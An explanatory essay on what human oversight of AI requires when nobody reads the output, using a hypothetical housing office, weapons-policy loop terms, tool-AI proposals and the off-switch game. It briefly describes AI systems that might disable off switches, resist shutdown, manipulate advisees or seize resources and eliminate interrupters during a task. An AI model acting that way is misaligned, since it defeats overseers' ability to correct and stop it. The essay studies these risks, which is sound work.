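# What a human's starting an AI system shows about oversight when nobody reads the output

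## Initiating, authorizing, reviewing and being accountable

A "human in the loop" is, roughly, a person who takes part in how an automated system works. Policymakers and companies often recommend having one. People often apply the phrase to any AI system that acts only when someone starts it, reasoning that whoever starts it can also decline to start it again, so a person stays in control. Human oversight is more demanding because it requires a prepared person who monitors the system and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Whether starting a system counts as overseeing it depends on what else the person does and what happens to the output.

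A clerk in a hypothetical housing office presses a button each morning. A language model then writes 400 letters to tenants about their rent, and the software sends them without anyone reading them. The office assures its tenants that there is a human in the loop. One call consists of the clerk's press and everything the system does in response until it returns. She can cancel a run in progress, and she can choose not to start one the next day.

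The assurance is partly true, since no letters would go out without the clerk. But a tenant who hears it will probably assume that someone looked at the letter, or at least that someone with the authority to send it decided to do so. The clerk may have done neither. To initiate a call is to cause it to happen, as the clerk does with each press. Authorizing means that someone entitled to do so permits a call to run or its output to take effect. In this office, the head of housing did this last spring for the whole scheme and has not thought about it since. To review a letter is to read it closely enough to judge it, before or after it reaches the tenant. A person is accountable for a letter if she owes others an answer for it and will face consequences if that answer is inadequate.

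Each of these can occur without the others. Suppose the head of housing suspends the scheme and a temporary worker who has not heard presses the button. He has initiated a call that nobody authorized. The head of housing has authorized thousands of letters without starting a run or reading any of them. An adviser at a tenants' charity who checks a letter against the rent account has reviewed it, probably better than anyone in the office would have, though she neither started nor authorized the run and is not accountable for it. If the tenant complains to an ombudsman, the chief executive is accountable and must reply, even though he may not have known how the letters were produced.

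When clerks typed their own letters, initiating, reviewing, authorizing and being accountable usually went together. A clerk had more or less read a letter by the time she finished typing it, and if she signed it, she both authorized it and became accountable for it. Perhaps this is why "a person started it" still sounds like a guarantee of oversight. With a call to a model, a person can produce 400 letters without learning anything about what is in them.

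### Unread in a folder, unread in the post

Suppose the model writes the same 400 letters and the software leaves them in a folder. Nobody reads these either, but no tenant has received one. The letters have not taken effect, meaning they have changed nothing outside the office's computers. The clerk can still read or delete them tomorrow, and her not having read them has so far done almost no harm.

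Reading the letters after they are posted may be too late to prevent harm, because a tenant may already have borrowed money to pay a debt she does not owe. The clerk still has what can be called stop power, the ability to halt a running call or to make no further calls, but it does not let the clerk undo what has already taken effect. If a wrong figure enters the letters on Monday and the first tenant rings about it at noon on Thursday, the office has by then sent four runs, or 1,600 letters. The three days between the first bad letter's arrival and the phone call are the detection delay, the time from when a harmful output takes effect to when someone who can stop the system learns of it. By refusing to press the button on Friday, the clerk spares Friday's tenants, but to put things right for the others the office would have to find out which letters were wrong and write again.

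Whether unread letters in a folder take effect depends on what happens to the folder next. If another program copies it into the tenants' online accounts every night, the letters take effect without anyone having opened them, and the clerk may not know that the program exists. A single setting can also change the outcome. Letters held until somebody releases them stay harmless if everybody forgets about them, but if the system is set to send them at noon unless somebody objects, they go out when everybody forgets.

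### Where the loop terms come from

The vocabulary of loops has an especially long history in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how much people are involved in their actions. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, under the oversight of an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch presented this as a division that people already often made.

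Human Rights Watch also classed a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was formally on the loop but supervised so little that the weapon was effectively out of it. In support, it quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The worry about a person who is present but contributes nothing is therefore as old as the popular use of these terms, and people on both sides of the weapons debate shared it.

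The US Department of Defense, in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a November 2012 version, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that a person activates can therefore still count as autonomous, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do after activation.

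A semi-autonomous system, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a type of target, such as a model of tank. The directive applies only to weapons, but the distinction also fits the housing office fairly well. A clerk who ticks the names of tenants who should receive a letter has selected them. If she instead tells the system to write to "everyone in arrears", she has named a class, and the software finds its members. She starts the system either way, but she decides about particular tenants only when she ticks their names.

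Human Rights Watch's terms overlap with the US Defense Department's but don't match them exactly. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) paired its own on-the-loop weapon with the department's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and its out-of-the-loop weapon with the "autonomous weapon system", while noting that the department's second term also includes supervised systems. Its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted that the department had deleted the word "human" before "operator". The deletion seems not to change the meaning, since the department's glossary defines an operator as a person. Before the 2023 revision, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the department's policy neither used the phrase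 "human in the loop" nor required such a person. The policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and how much is appropriate remains open.

Two other parts of the directive are relevant to the clerk. The directive places a duty of care on people who authorize the use of a weapon, direct its use, or operate it. The department therefore recognizes that different people may authorize and operate a weapon, and it does not let one person's care excuse another's carelessness. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon also requires that operators be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

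These definitions may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if a revision limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, points out a difficulty with the existing categories, which is that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. A housing office could have the same problem if a written rule required a clerk to read each letter but the software sent the letters whether or not she did.

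*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three lineages that have merged in talk about AI. In aviation, the human is a user who prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorizes consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies feedback that developers can use for training. So one listener may expect the person in the loop to be vigilant, while another expects them to give permission or label data. Merely starting the machine doesn't make someone a human in the loop in any of the three lineages.

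### Gate, switch and overseer

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes defining "in the loop" and "on the loop" by what a person's contribution causes. A human is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot effectively generate an output without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process generates its output by default, but her intervention could prevent, modify or override that output or the process itself.

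Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with levels 5 and 6 of the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out anyway. These are adjacent degrees of machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider the person's causal role different in kind, because doing nothing stops the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6. The folder that waits for a release works like level 5, and the folder that empties automatically at noon works like level 6.

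A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate on this account, however routine it has become. It follows that a person can be in the loop while exercising no judgment whatever, and Baum and Laux accept this. They keep oversight as a separate notion with its own requirements. A human overseer must have systematic preparation for the task and a position from which she can consciously monitor operations and intervene, if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. Somebody who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them is in the loop and is not an overseer. (European law on automated decisions has tests of human involvement of its own.)

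What follows applies Baum and Laux's definitions to a housing office, a case they did not consider. Their nearest example is a self-driving car. The driver is in the loop for the destination, because the car cannot set or change it without the driver. The driver is only on the loop for the route, which the car chooses and changes by default but the driver can override. Like the driver with the destination, the clerk is in the loop for whether letters go out this morning, because none go out unless she presses the button.

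It seems right to treat starting a process as one contribution, and to ask separately whether a person contributes to each decision made after the start. No sentence in any letter would exist without the clerk's press, but if that put her in the loop for every sentence, setting a destination would put the driver in the loop for every turn the car makes. For Baum and Laux, the answer depends on which process one has in mind. If it is the morning's run, the clerk is a gate. If it is the process that settles what letter 212 says about a tenant's debt, she contributes nothing, because that process runs to its end by default once the call is under way. The Department of Defense draws much the same distinction with "once activated".

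With respect to the content of the letters, the clerk is at most on the loop. She is formally on the loop if she can halt the run, because the definition requires only that some possible intervention of hers would prevent the output. Even a cancel command three menus deep would be enough. How much oversight this gives her depends largely on speed. Baum and Laux say that the driver is not meaningfully on the loop in real time during automatic emergency braking, because the car brakes too fast for anyone to correct it. If the software takes an hour to send 400 letters, the clerk can halt it before they have all gone out. If it takes four seconds, she is in the same position as the driver, and her power to halt the run is mostly formal.

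The clerk is also not an overseer, because she monitors nothing and nobody has prepared her to. Baum and Laux point out that someone who watches a process and deliberately leaves it alone makes no causal difference to the particular output, but her restraint still certifies it, because she would have prevented a defective one. The clerk leaves the run alone every morning too, and from outside the two look the same, but she certifies nothing by doing so, because a defective letter would have gone out too.

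The 2012 and 2026 terms lead to different conclusions here. By the standard Human Rights Watch applied to weapons, supervision this thin would put the letters effectively out of the loop. By Baum and Laux's definitions, the clerk is still on the loop, but oversight is missing. The older standard has the advantage that the office cannot take credit for a cancel command that nobody has reason to use. The newer definitions are more exact about what is missing, and so about what the office would have to add. But because Baum and Laux define oversight as a corrective role, they have the awkward consequence that carefully reading every letter before releasing it would not make the clerk an overseer. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but warn that this brings conflicts of interest and a tendency to defer to the machine. The label hardly matters to the tenant, since a careful reader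 would have caught the wrong figure before release whether or not that reader counted as an overseer.

Review can also happen after the letters have been sent. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who can intervene before a particular output takes effect, even with some delay, from one who reads logs or audits afterwards and can change only how the system behaves in future. They call another mode, setting limits before the system runs, anticipatory. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed a real case of review after the fact for three months. In a university statistics course, 159 students worked on exercises with an AI learning assistant, and eight tutors each had to read at least five of the logged conversations a week and comment on what the assistant had done. The students initiated the conversations, and the tutors reviewed some of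 them long after the students had read the answers. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the comments before exposing students to any changes, and the course used the comments to update the assistant only once. Tutors complained that they could not see whether their interventions made any difference.

The reviewers knew the subject and reviewed honestly, but they had very little power over the conversations they read. The clerk, by contrast, has power over the run but doesn't know what it produces.

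### What a stop button supplies

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly mitigating risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, each to a degree that suits the context.

Causal power is the power to make a difference to the relevant part of the world, and what it requires varies with the system. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. The ways of intervening they list include stopping a system's operation and undoing its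 decisions. The clerk has a working stop button but cannot undo decisions. Since the relevant part of the world here is what tenants receive, her power covers only the letters that have not yet been sent.

Epistemic access is sufficient but not necessarily perfect knowledge of one's decision situation, which includes knowing that a risk is at hand and which action would avert it. The clerk knows what her button does but not whether she should use it on a given morning. If she halts a run, she does so on a hunch or for a reason unrelated to the letters.

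She could acquire this knowledge without reading all 400 letters. Sterz and colleagues mention tools that select outputs for a person to review, and an alert for any letter that demands more than the rent account shows would serve her better than an hour of skimming. Reading the letters would not guarantee that she found the errors either. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI systems make errors in patterns that reviewers do not reliably detect. For instance, a clerk who checks a letter against the model's own summary of the tenancy will find that the two agree, so she needs information that does not come from the model. Perhaps the condition should be that somebody who can stop the system must learn something about its outputs, by reading or otherwise, before they do damage, which nobody in the housing office does.

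Self-control, in this account, means that a person can decide on a course of action and then carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of somebody who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The clerk presumably has self-control now, though pressing the button does not give it to her. Requiring her to read all 400 letters, an obvious remedy, would put that self-control at risk. At a minute a letter, the reading would take six hours and forty minutes, and few people could stay attentive at such a job. By the third week, she might well be scrolling through the letters without reading them.

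The last question is whether the clerk has fitting intentions, meaning intentions that suit her role. Here, that means intending to reduce risk while giving other interests their due. She may wish the tenants well, but if her manager judges her by the number of letters sent, she has a reason to let a doubtful run finish. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must both recruit the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the program that ranks them.

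The power to stop the system therefore supplies only part of one of the four conditions. The clerk may meet others for unrelated reasons, but she has no epistemic access, and without it she cannot apply the others to the output. This need not be a serious failing. For Sterz and colleagues, effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. An office takes a small risk if it sends out 400 unread notices about a change in the bin collection, and a large one if the letters threaten eviction, though the clerk presses the same button in both cases.

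Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control together as moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, the clerk is not responsible for the wrong figure in letter 212, since she had no idea of it. She may well be responsible for sending 400 letters that she knew nobody had read, because she could have declined to send them. Some of that blame may belong to the head of housing, who set the job up this way, since the account allows several people to share responsibility for the same risk.

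Sterz and colleagues understand accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. They expect it to make people more attentive on the whole, but they also see that it can backfire. If a person has to file a report whenever she overrides the system but never when she lets it run, she may leave alone an output she believes is wrong. An office could cause this unintentionally by asking the clerk to account only for cancelled runs.

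The person who starts a machine does not automatically become accountable for what it does. Human Rights Watch considered who could answer for a robot's unlawful attack: the commander who deployed it, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself. It found none of these options satisfactory, and thought it arguably unfair to hold any of the first three liable for what the robot did on its own. A housing office is in an easier position, since somebody can decide in advance that the landlord answers for every letter sent under its name. Somebody still has to make that decision, because starting the system does not establish who is accountable.

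The table shows how the four acts and the loop terms apply to six versions of the housing office. In each version, the landlord has accepted that it is accountable for its letters, and the table lists anyone else who would be accountable for their own part.

| Arrangement | Initiates | Authorizes | Reviews | Accountable | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A timer starts the run and the letters go out; nobody is on duty | The timer, which someone set long ago | Head of housing, once, for the scheme | Nobody | Landlord | Out of the loop |
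| The clerk presses the button and 400 letters go out unread; she can halt the run | Clerk | Head of housing, once, for the scheme | Nobody | Landlord | In the loop as to whether letters go; formally on it as to what they say; no overseer |
| The letters wait in a folder; the clerk must release each one and does so without reading | Clerk | Clerk, letter by letter, in form only | Nobody | Landlord, and the clerk for her releases | In the loop; no overseer |
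| The letters wait in a folder; the clerk checks each against the rent account and then releases it | Clerk | Clerk, letter by letter | Clerk, before effect | Landlord, and the clerk for her releases | In the loop; an overseer only if she also holds that role |
| The letters go out at noon unless a trained officer, who checks those that an alert picks out, withdraws them | Clerk | Head of housing, once, for the scheme | Officer, some letters, before effect | Landlord, and the officer for her checks | Officer on the loop, and an overseer |
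| The letters go out at once; an auditor reads fifty every Friday and can have the scheme changed | Clerk | Head of housing, once, for the scheme | Auditor, some letters, after effect | Landlord, and the auditor for her audit | Auditor on the loop, for future runs only |

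## Tool AI proposals and the reader they assume

The model in the housing office writes nothing until the clerk presses the button. Several writers on advanced AI have treated this property as a reason to consider a system safe, or at least safer than one that acts on its own. They were thinking of far more capable systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match or outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking. If their reasoning works for those systems, it should also work for a model that writes rent letters.

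A system that acts only when asked seems to have three advantages. It does nothing between calls, so people have a chance to look at what it has done. Each call has a bounded task. And people can shut the system down without its cooperation by not calling it again. These advantages hold even if nobody reads the output. But tool AI proposals also assume that a person reads the output after the system finishes, and much of the safety comes from that.

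### Four proposals

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped run, did not recommend SI, a charity concerned with the dangers of AGI. One of his objections was that SI neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both use existing data to calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including the action's likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. Google Maps, his example of a tool, ranks routes and displays the best one for the driver to "consider, use and export or discard".

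On this view, a tool would have no reason to trick anybody because it has no aim that a trick would serve. Karnofsky acknowledged that it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. With Google Maps this hardly matters, because the driver looks at the route. If it goes through the city centre when she wanted to go around, she changes the settings.

He distinguished his tool from an oracle, which he took to be a goal-directed agent that people have either confined or designed to answer helpfully. Nick Bostrom discussed both in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which quotes the book at length, Bostrom granted that people can easily confine an oracle. They can also check some answers with little effort, since a solution to a hard puzzle is often easy to verify, and can check a random sample of others with more effort. But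 he warned that an oracle's operator could misuse it, and that much might depend on which questions people ask and how they pass on the answers.

Bostrom also doubted that tools were as safe as they looked. Software that plans its own search for a solution might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it, and might then act on that plan. The harm would happen during a call, before there was any answer to read.

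*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed getting the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, such as translation or engineering design. Each would deliver a bounded result with bounded time and resources. Such a service would do its job worse if it tried to preserve itself or hoard resources, which gives some reason to expect that it wouldn't resist being shut down.

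A system that only gives advice still affects the world through the people who take the advice, and Drexler asked how to keep it from manipulating them. Suppose that a client accepts a piece of advice with probability *p*, that the outcome is worth *v* to her if she accepts, and that nothing happens if she refuses. Developers who optimize the system for results reward it for a high *p* × *v*. Advice worth 6 that she is certain to accept then scores 6, while advice worth 10 that she accepts half the time scores only 5. If the developers instead score the results assuming that she accepts, *p* drops out, the better advice scores higher, 10 to 6, and being more persuasive doesn't raise the score. The client can then choose among several options, each with an undistorted account of its drawbacks and risks.

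Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that explain the available data. Another estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is correct, averaging over those theories. The system keeps no memory between queries, so it lacks the persistent state that, in their view, a goal requires. Scientists would use its answers to choose and run experiments, and could ask it to justify any part of an explanation. The proposal also includes a guardrail that checks outputs before they can affect the world. A second copy of the system estimates the probability that an answer or action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if that probability is above a set threshold.

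| Proposal | What it draws from acting only when asked | What it draws from a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | It calculates from data it already has and stops at a display | Someone compares the options, notices a wrong ranking and discards it |
| Bostrom's oracle | It acts only by answering, so people can confine it | Someone checks answers, or a sample of them, and decides who hears them |
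| Drexler's services | Bounded results, resources and time leave little reason to resist a shutdown | Someone explains what they want and chooses among options |
| Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI | It carries no memory or goals from one query to the next | Someone asks for reasons and decides which experiments to run; the guardrail does part of the checking |

### The same systems without a reader

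Now suppose that nobody reads the answers and that a program carries them out.

Even when nobody reads the output, the system does nothing between calls. That would be equally true if a timer started it, so this advantage comes from the engineering and depends little on the person who makes the calls. She adds the power to stop making them. She can still do that without reading the output, but she has little basis for deciding when to do it. The value of stopping, for someone in her position, depends on how likely the system is to do harm and on what would be lost by stopping.

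The task can also stay bounded, as long as somebody has set limits on it. A run of 400 letters can mislead at most 400 tenants, which may or may not be tolerable. The limit doesn't affect whether the letters are correct.

Drexler's safeguard against manipulation still holds when a program accepts every option, because *p* equals 1, both ways of scoring come to *v*, and there is nobody to persuade. However, there is also nobody to refuse an option because of its risks. An honest description of those risks protects a client who reads it and picks something else, but a program that always takes the top option ignores the description. Drexler notes that avoiding options that meet a request perversely depends on the quality of the options and their assessment.

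By Karnofsky's standard, the housing office is running an agent, even if the model it bought is a tool. He calls a system an agent if it calculates the best action and then executes it, and it should make no difference that two programs share the work. When he called Google Maps a tool, he specified that he meant the complete software package, including the display. The housing office's complete package includes the software that posts the letters.

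The short post *Tools want to become agents* describes how this could go further. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well involve running it as an agent. A reader could reject that recommendation, but a program that carries out plans would start the agent.

The guardrail holds up best without a human reader because it never depended on one. Suppose the office adds one that blocks any letter it estimates has more than a 1% chance of demanding the wrong sum. If its estimates are accurate, a run of 400 letters will contain at most four wrong ones on average. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrails they could build soon, from existing language models, would not be perfectly reliable. A checker that resembles the model it checks may share its mistakes. Somebody also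 has to choose the threshold and deal with the blocked letters. Still, the guardrail would give the tenants real protection whether a clerk or a timer started the run.

### When an unread answer does nothing

Defenders of tool AI can reasonably reply that a tool only produces answers, and an answer has no effect if nobody reads it. On this view, if people stop reading the output, the system becomes useless before it becomes dangerous.

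That is true of letters in a folder that nobody opens and no program copies. Bengio and colleagues use a version of the idea as a safety measure. A forecast can change the event it predicts, as when a prediction about an election affects the vote, so they suggest asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the answer has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. This removes one way for the system to choose an answer for its effects. People will in fact see the answer, so Bengio and colleagues would also have a second copy of the system assess whether revealing it might cause harm.

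The reply fails when an answer can take effect without anyone judging it first. For example, software may post it, run it as a command, or pass it to another program as input. Bengio and colleagues explain how a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps inadvertently. A program repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out each answer, and includes the results in the next query. Scientist AI would still only be answering questions, with the program supplying the memory and the actions.

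A tenant who opens her letter is a reader, but Karnofsky had in mind a reader who could discard an answer before it had any effect. Even that reader couldn't help with Bostrom's worry about a harmful search, because the search does its damage before it produces an answer.

So the defender's reply holds for an answer that has no way to affect the world. But people seldom want such an answer. As Gwern notes, there is little point in getting directions unless you then drive.

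### Why users remove the human step

The "want" in Gwern's "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" is a figure of speech. The economic half of the argument is that users want results, and advice on how to get them is only a substitute. An agent that delivers the result will therefore tend to displace a tool that leaves work for a person, especially where people compete.

Part of the pressure comes from speed. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to dominate. Gwern applies this to a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, so improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. More generally, if the human step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, improving everything else can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If the housing office's software needs four seconds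 for 400 letters and a careful reader needs six hours and forty minutes, the reader accounts for more than 99.9% of the time. A faster model could save the office at most four seconds, while dropping the reader would save most of a working day.

People may also contribute less as the machine improves. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Users also check a tool less as they come to trust it, so an employee who used to read its output can end up approving it unread, without the office ever deciding on that change.

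The other half of Gwern's argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose what data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to try. This may well be right, but it has less to do with the human reader. Most of these choices happen inside training or inside a computation, so people can allow them and still read the finished output. YouTube's recommendations are a harder case, because the system has to let its outputs take effect in order to learn from them. According to Gwern, YouTube got a large improvement by replacing a system that only predicted the next video with one that also considered how its recommendations affect viewers later on.

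Karnofsky had already answered a version of the economic argument, in which people build agents to gain power before their rivals do. He thought anyone who did so would be deliberately ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that security measures were needed to stop them. This answer fits someone about to unleash an AGI better than it fits a housing manager who wants the post to go out. The manager is ignoring very little, since each decision to read less seems reasonable when he makes it. Karnofsky himself would let a tool skip human review of particular steps in collecting data once it was clear that those steps worked as intended.

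In a more general reply, Drexler accepts that speed favours direct AI control in tactical tasks such as missile defence and high-frequency trading. But he argues that strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow time to think, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority. He also considers human oversight valuable in design work, because finding out what people want is part of the job.

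This argument is persuasive for a few weighty decisions, but less so for letters. Tenants don't need letters within four seconds, so the main obstacle to having someone read them is the reader's wages. Each letter probably looks too minor to justify that expense, though a mistaken eviction threat is not minor to the family that receives it. Drexler also suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a gut choice. That keeps a person in charge in some sense, but most of the safety then depends on the presumption that the options are excellent.

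The human step may still survive in some places. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents there, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will remain. So far developers have followed that pressure. In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that practically all software worked as a tool or could easily do so. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are now trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

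### One start, thousands of steps

A person using Karnofsky's tool asks a question, gets an answer and decides what to ask next. If a program generates the next question instead, the person can start thousands of steps with one press of a button. These steps are all part of one call, since the system has not yet returned.

This weakens the idea that the person has started a bounded task. Suppose the office lets its model pursue arrears by itself. It writes to a tenant, reads her reply, offers her a payment plan and contacts the benefits office about her claim. Karnofsky's tool took its data as fixed, but here each step changes the data for the next. The model's action at step 900 depends on replies that nobody had written when the clerk pressed the button. The clerk knew the goal was to collect the arrears, but she could not have known what the task would include.

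Small risks also add up. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something harmful, and steps fail independently, the chance of at least one harmful action in 2,000 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If failures cluster, more runs will have none, but those with failures will have more of them on average.

People can restore the bounds on a run. Karnofsky suggested that a process of self-improvement could end after a set number of rounds, and Drexler's services have limits on time and resources. Such limits control how long a run lasts and the resources it uses, but they don't necessarily limit the harm, since 400 eviction threats can go out in four seconds. A rule against sending letters for more than the rent account shows is owed would protect the tenants better, and it would work equally well if no person started the run.

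The clerk can still halt the run at any step. When she asked one question at a time, the system stopped after each answer, which gave her a natural point to read it and decide whether to continue. A run of 2,000 steps has no such point unless somebody builds one in.

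## The off-switch game and the value of an uninformed stop

The clerk can halt a run of letters at any step, but it isn't obvious what that power is worth if she has read none of them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to calculate it, using a small mathematical model of a person with an off switch. Almost any goal seems to give a machine a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once somebody has switched it off. In the model, whether the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone depends on what the person at the switch knows.

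### A robot that waits for an answer

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot can take an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* is negative if the action would do harm. The robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible, but it has only a range of estimates of *U*. It moves first and can act at once, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

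| Robot's move | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Announce and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the human is rational and knows *U*. She allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so waiting always produces the larger of *U* and 0. The average value of waiting is E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the possible values of *U*, weighted by their probabilities. Acting at once is worth E[*U*] on average, so without the human the robot can do no better than max(E[*U*], 0).

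The two expressions differ because the human, who knows *U*, decides case by case, whereas the robot has to make one decision for all the cases it can't tell apart. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here, the human's answer gives the robot information about whether *U* is positive.

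The advantage disappears if her answer has nothing to do with *U*. If she allows the action with a fixed probability *r*, waiting is worth *r* × E[*U*], which never beats the better of acting and switching off. From the robot's side, such a human is no more useful than lightning that sometimes cuts the power. A more general formula covers people who are partly reliable. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

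Δ = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

*S* is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her choices don't depend on the action's value, *S* is zero and only the loss from being overruled remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because a toddler could press it but would hardly know when to.

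The game also assumes that the human considers each action when the robot asks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps. At each step, the system either proceeds or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. This larger model reduces to the off-switch game only if the human oversees whenever the system asks, and overseeing means either permitting the action or shutting the system down. In the housing office, the software acts without asking the clerk, who doesn't look at its output.

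### The letters with and without a reader

Suppose a good letter is worth +1 and a harmful one −50, and that 1% of the letters are harmful. If the office sends them all, the average value of a letter is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49. Someone who knew which letters were harmful would stop only those, which would raise the average to 0.99. The clerk doesn't know, so she can only send them all or send none. She should send them all, for an average of 0.49, the same as if she had no button. If she halts one run in ten on a hunch before any letters go out, the average falls to 0.44.

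If 3% of the letters are harmful, sending them all is worth 0.97 − 1.50 = −0.53 a letter. The clerk's button lets her raise the average to 0 by never sending anything, but to know that this is better, she would have to know that the rate is 3% and not 1%. The letters stop being worth sending when more than one in 51 (just under 2%) is harmful, and a clerk who has seen no letters can't tell whether the rate is above that unless somebody else finds out and tells her.

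A reader can help without catching every harmful letter. If she catches a share *q* of them and never withholds a good one, the average in the 1% case is 0.49 + 0.5*q*. In the 3% case it is −0.53 + 1.5*q*, so sending the rest is better than sending nothing only if she catches more than about 35% of the harmful letters.

| Average value of a letter | 1% harmful | 3% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0.49 | −0.53 |
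| Send all or none, knowing only the rate | 0.49 | 0 |
| A reader catches half the harmful letters | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| A reader catches every harmful letter | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Real readers also make the opposite mistake of withholding good letters. If the reader withholds a share *f* of them, the average in the 1% case becomes 0.49 + 0.5*q* − 0.99*f*. She improves on sending everything only if she is at least about twice as likely to withhold a harmful letter as a good one. A reader who withholds letters at random lowers the average, however many she withholds.

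The office can also make the button useful without anyone reading every letter. Suppose it considers rates of 1% and 3% equally likely. Sending everything is then worth −0.02 a letter on average, so without more information the best choice is to send nothing. If the office learns the rate first, it can send the letters only if the rate is 1%, which is worth 0.245 a letter on average. Suppose an auditor reads 200 letters and concludes that the rate is 3% if at least four are harmful, and 1% otherwise. If she can recognize harmful letters, she would be right about 85% of the time at either rate, and acting on her conclusion would be worth about 0.17 a letter on average. The audit gives whoever holds the button a reason to press it or leave it alone, though it doesn't protect any particular tenant.

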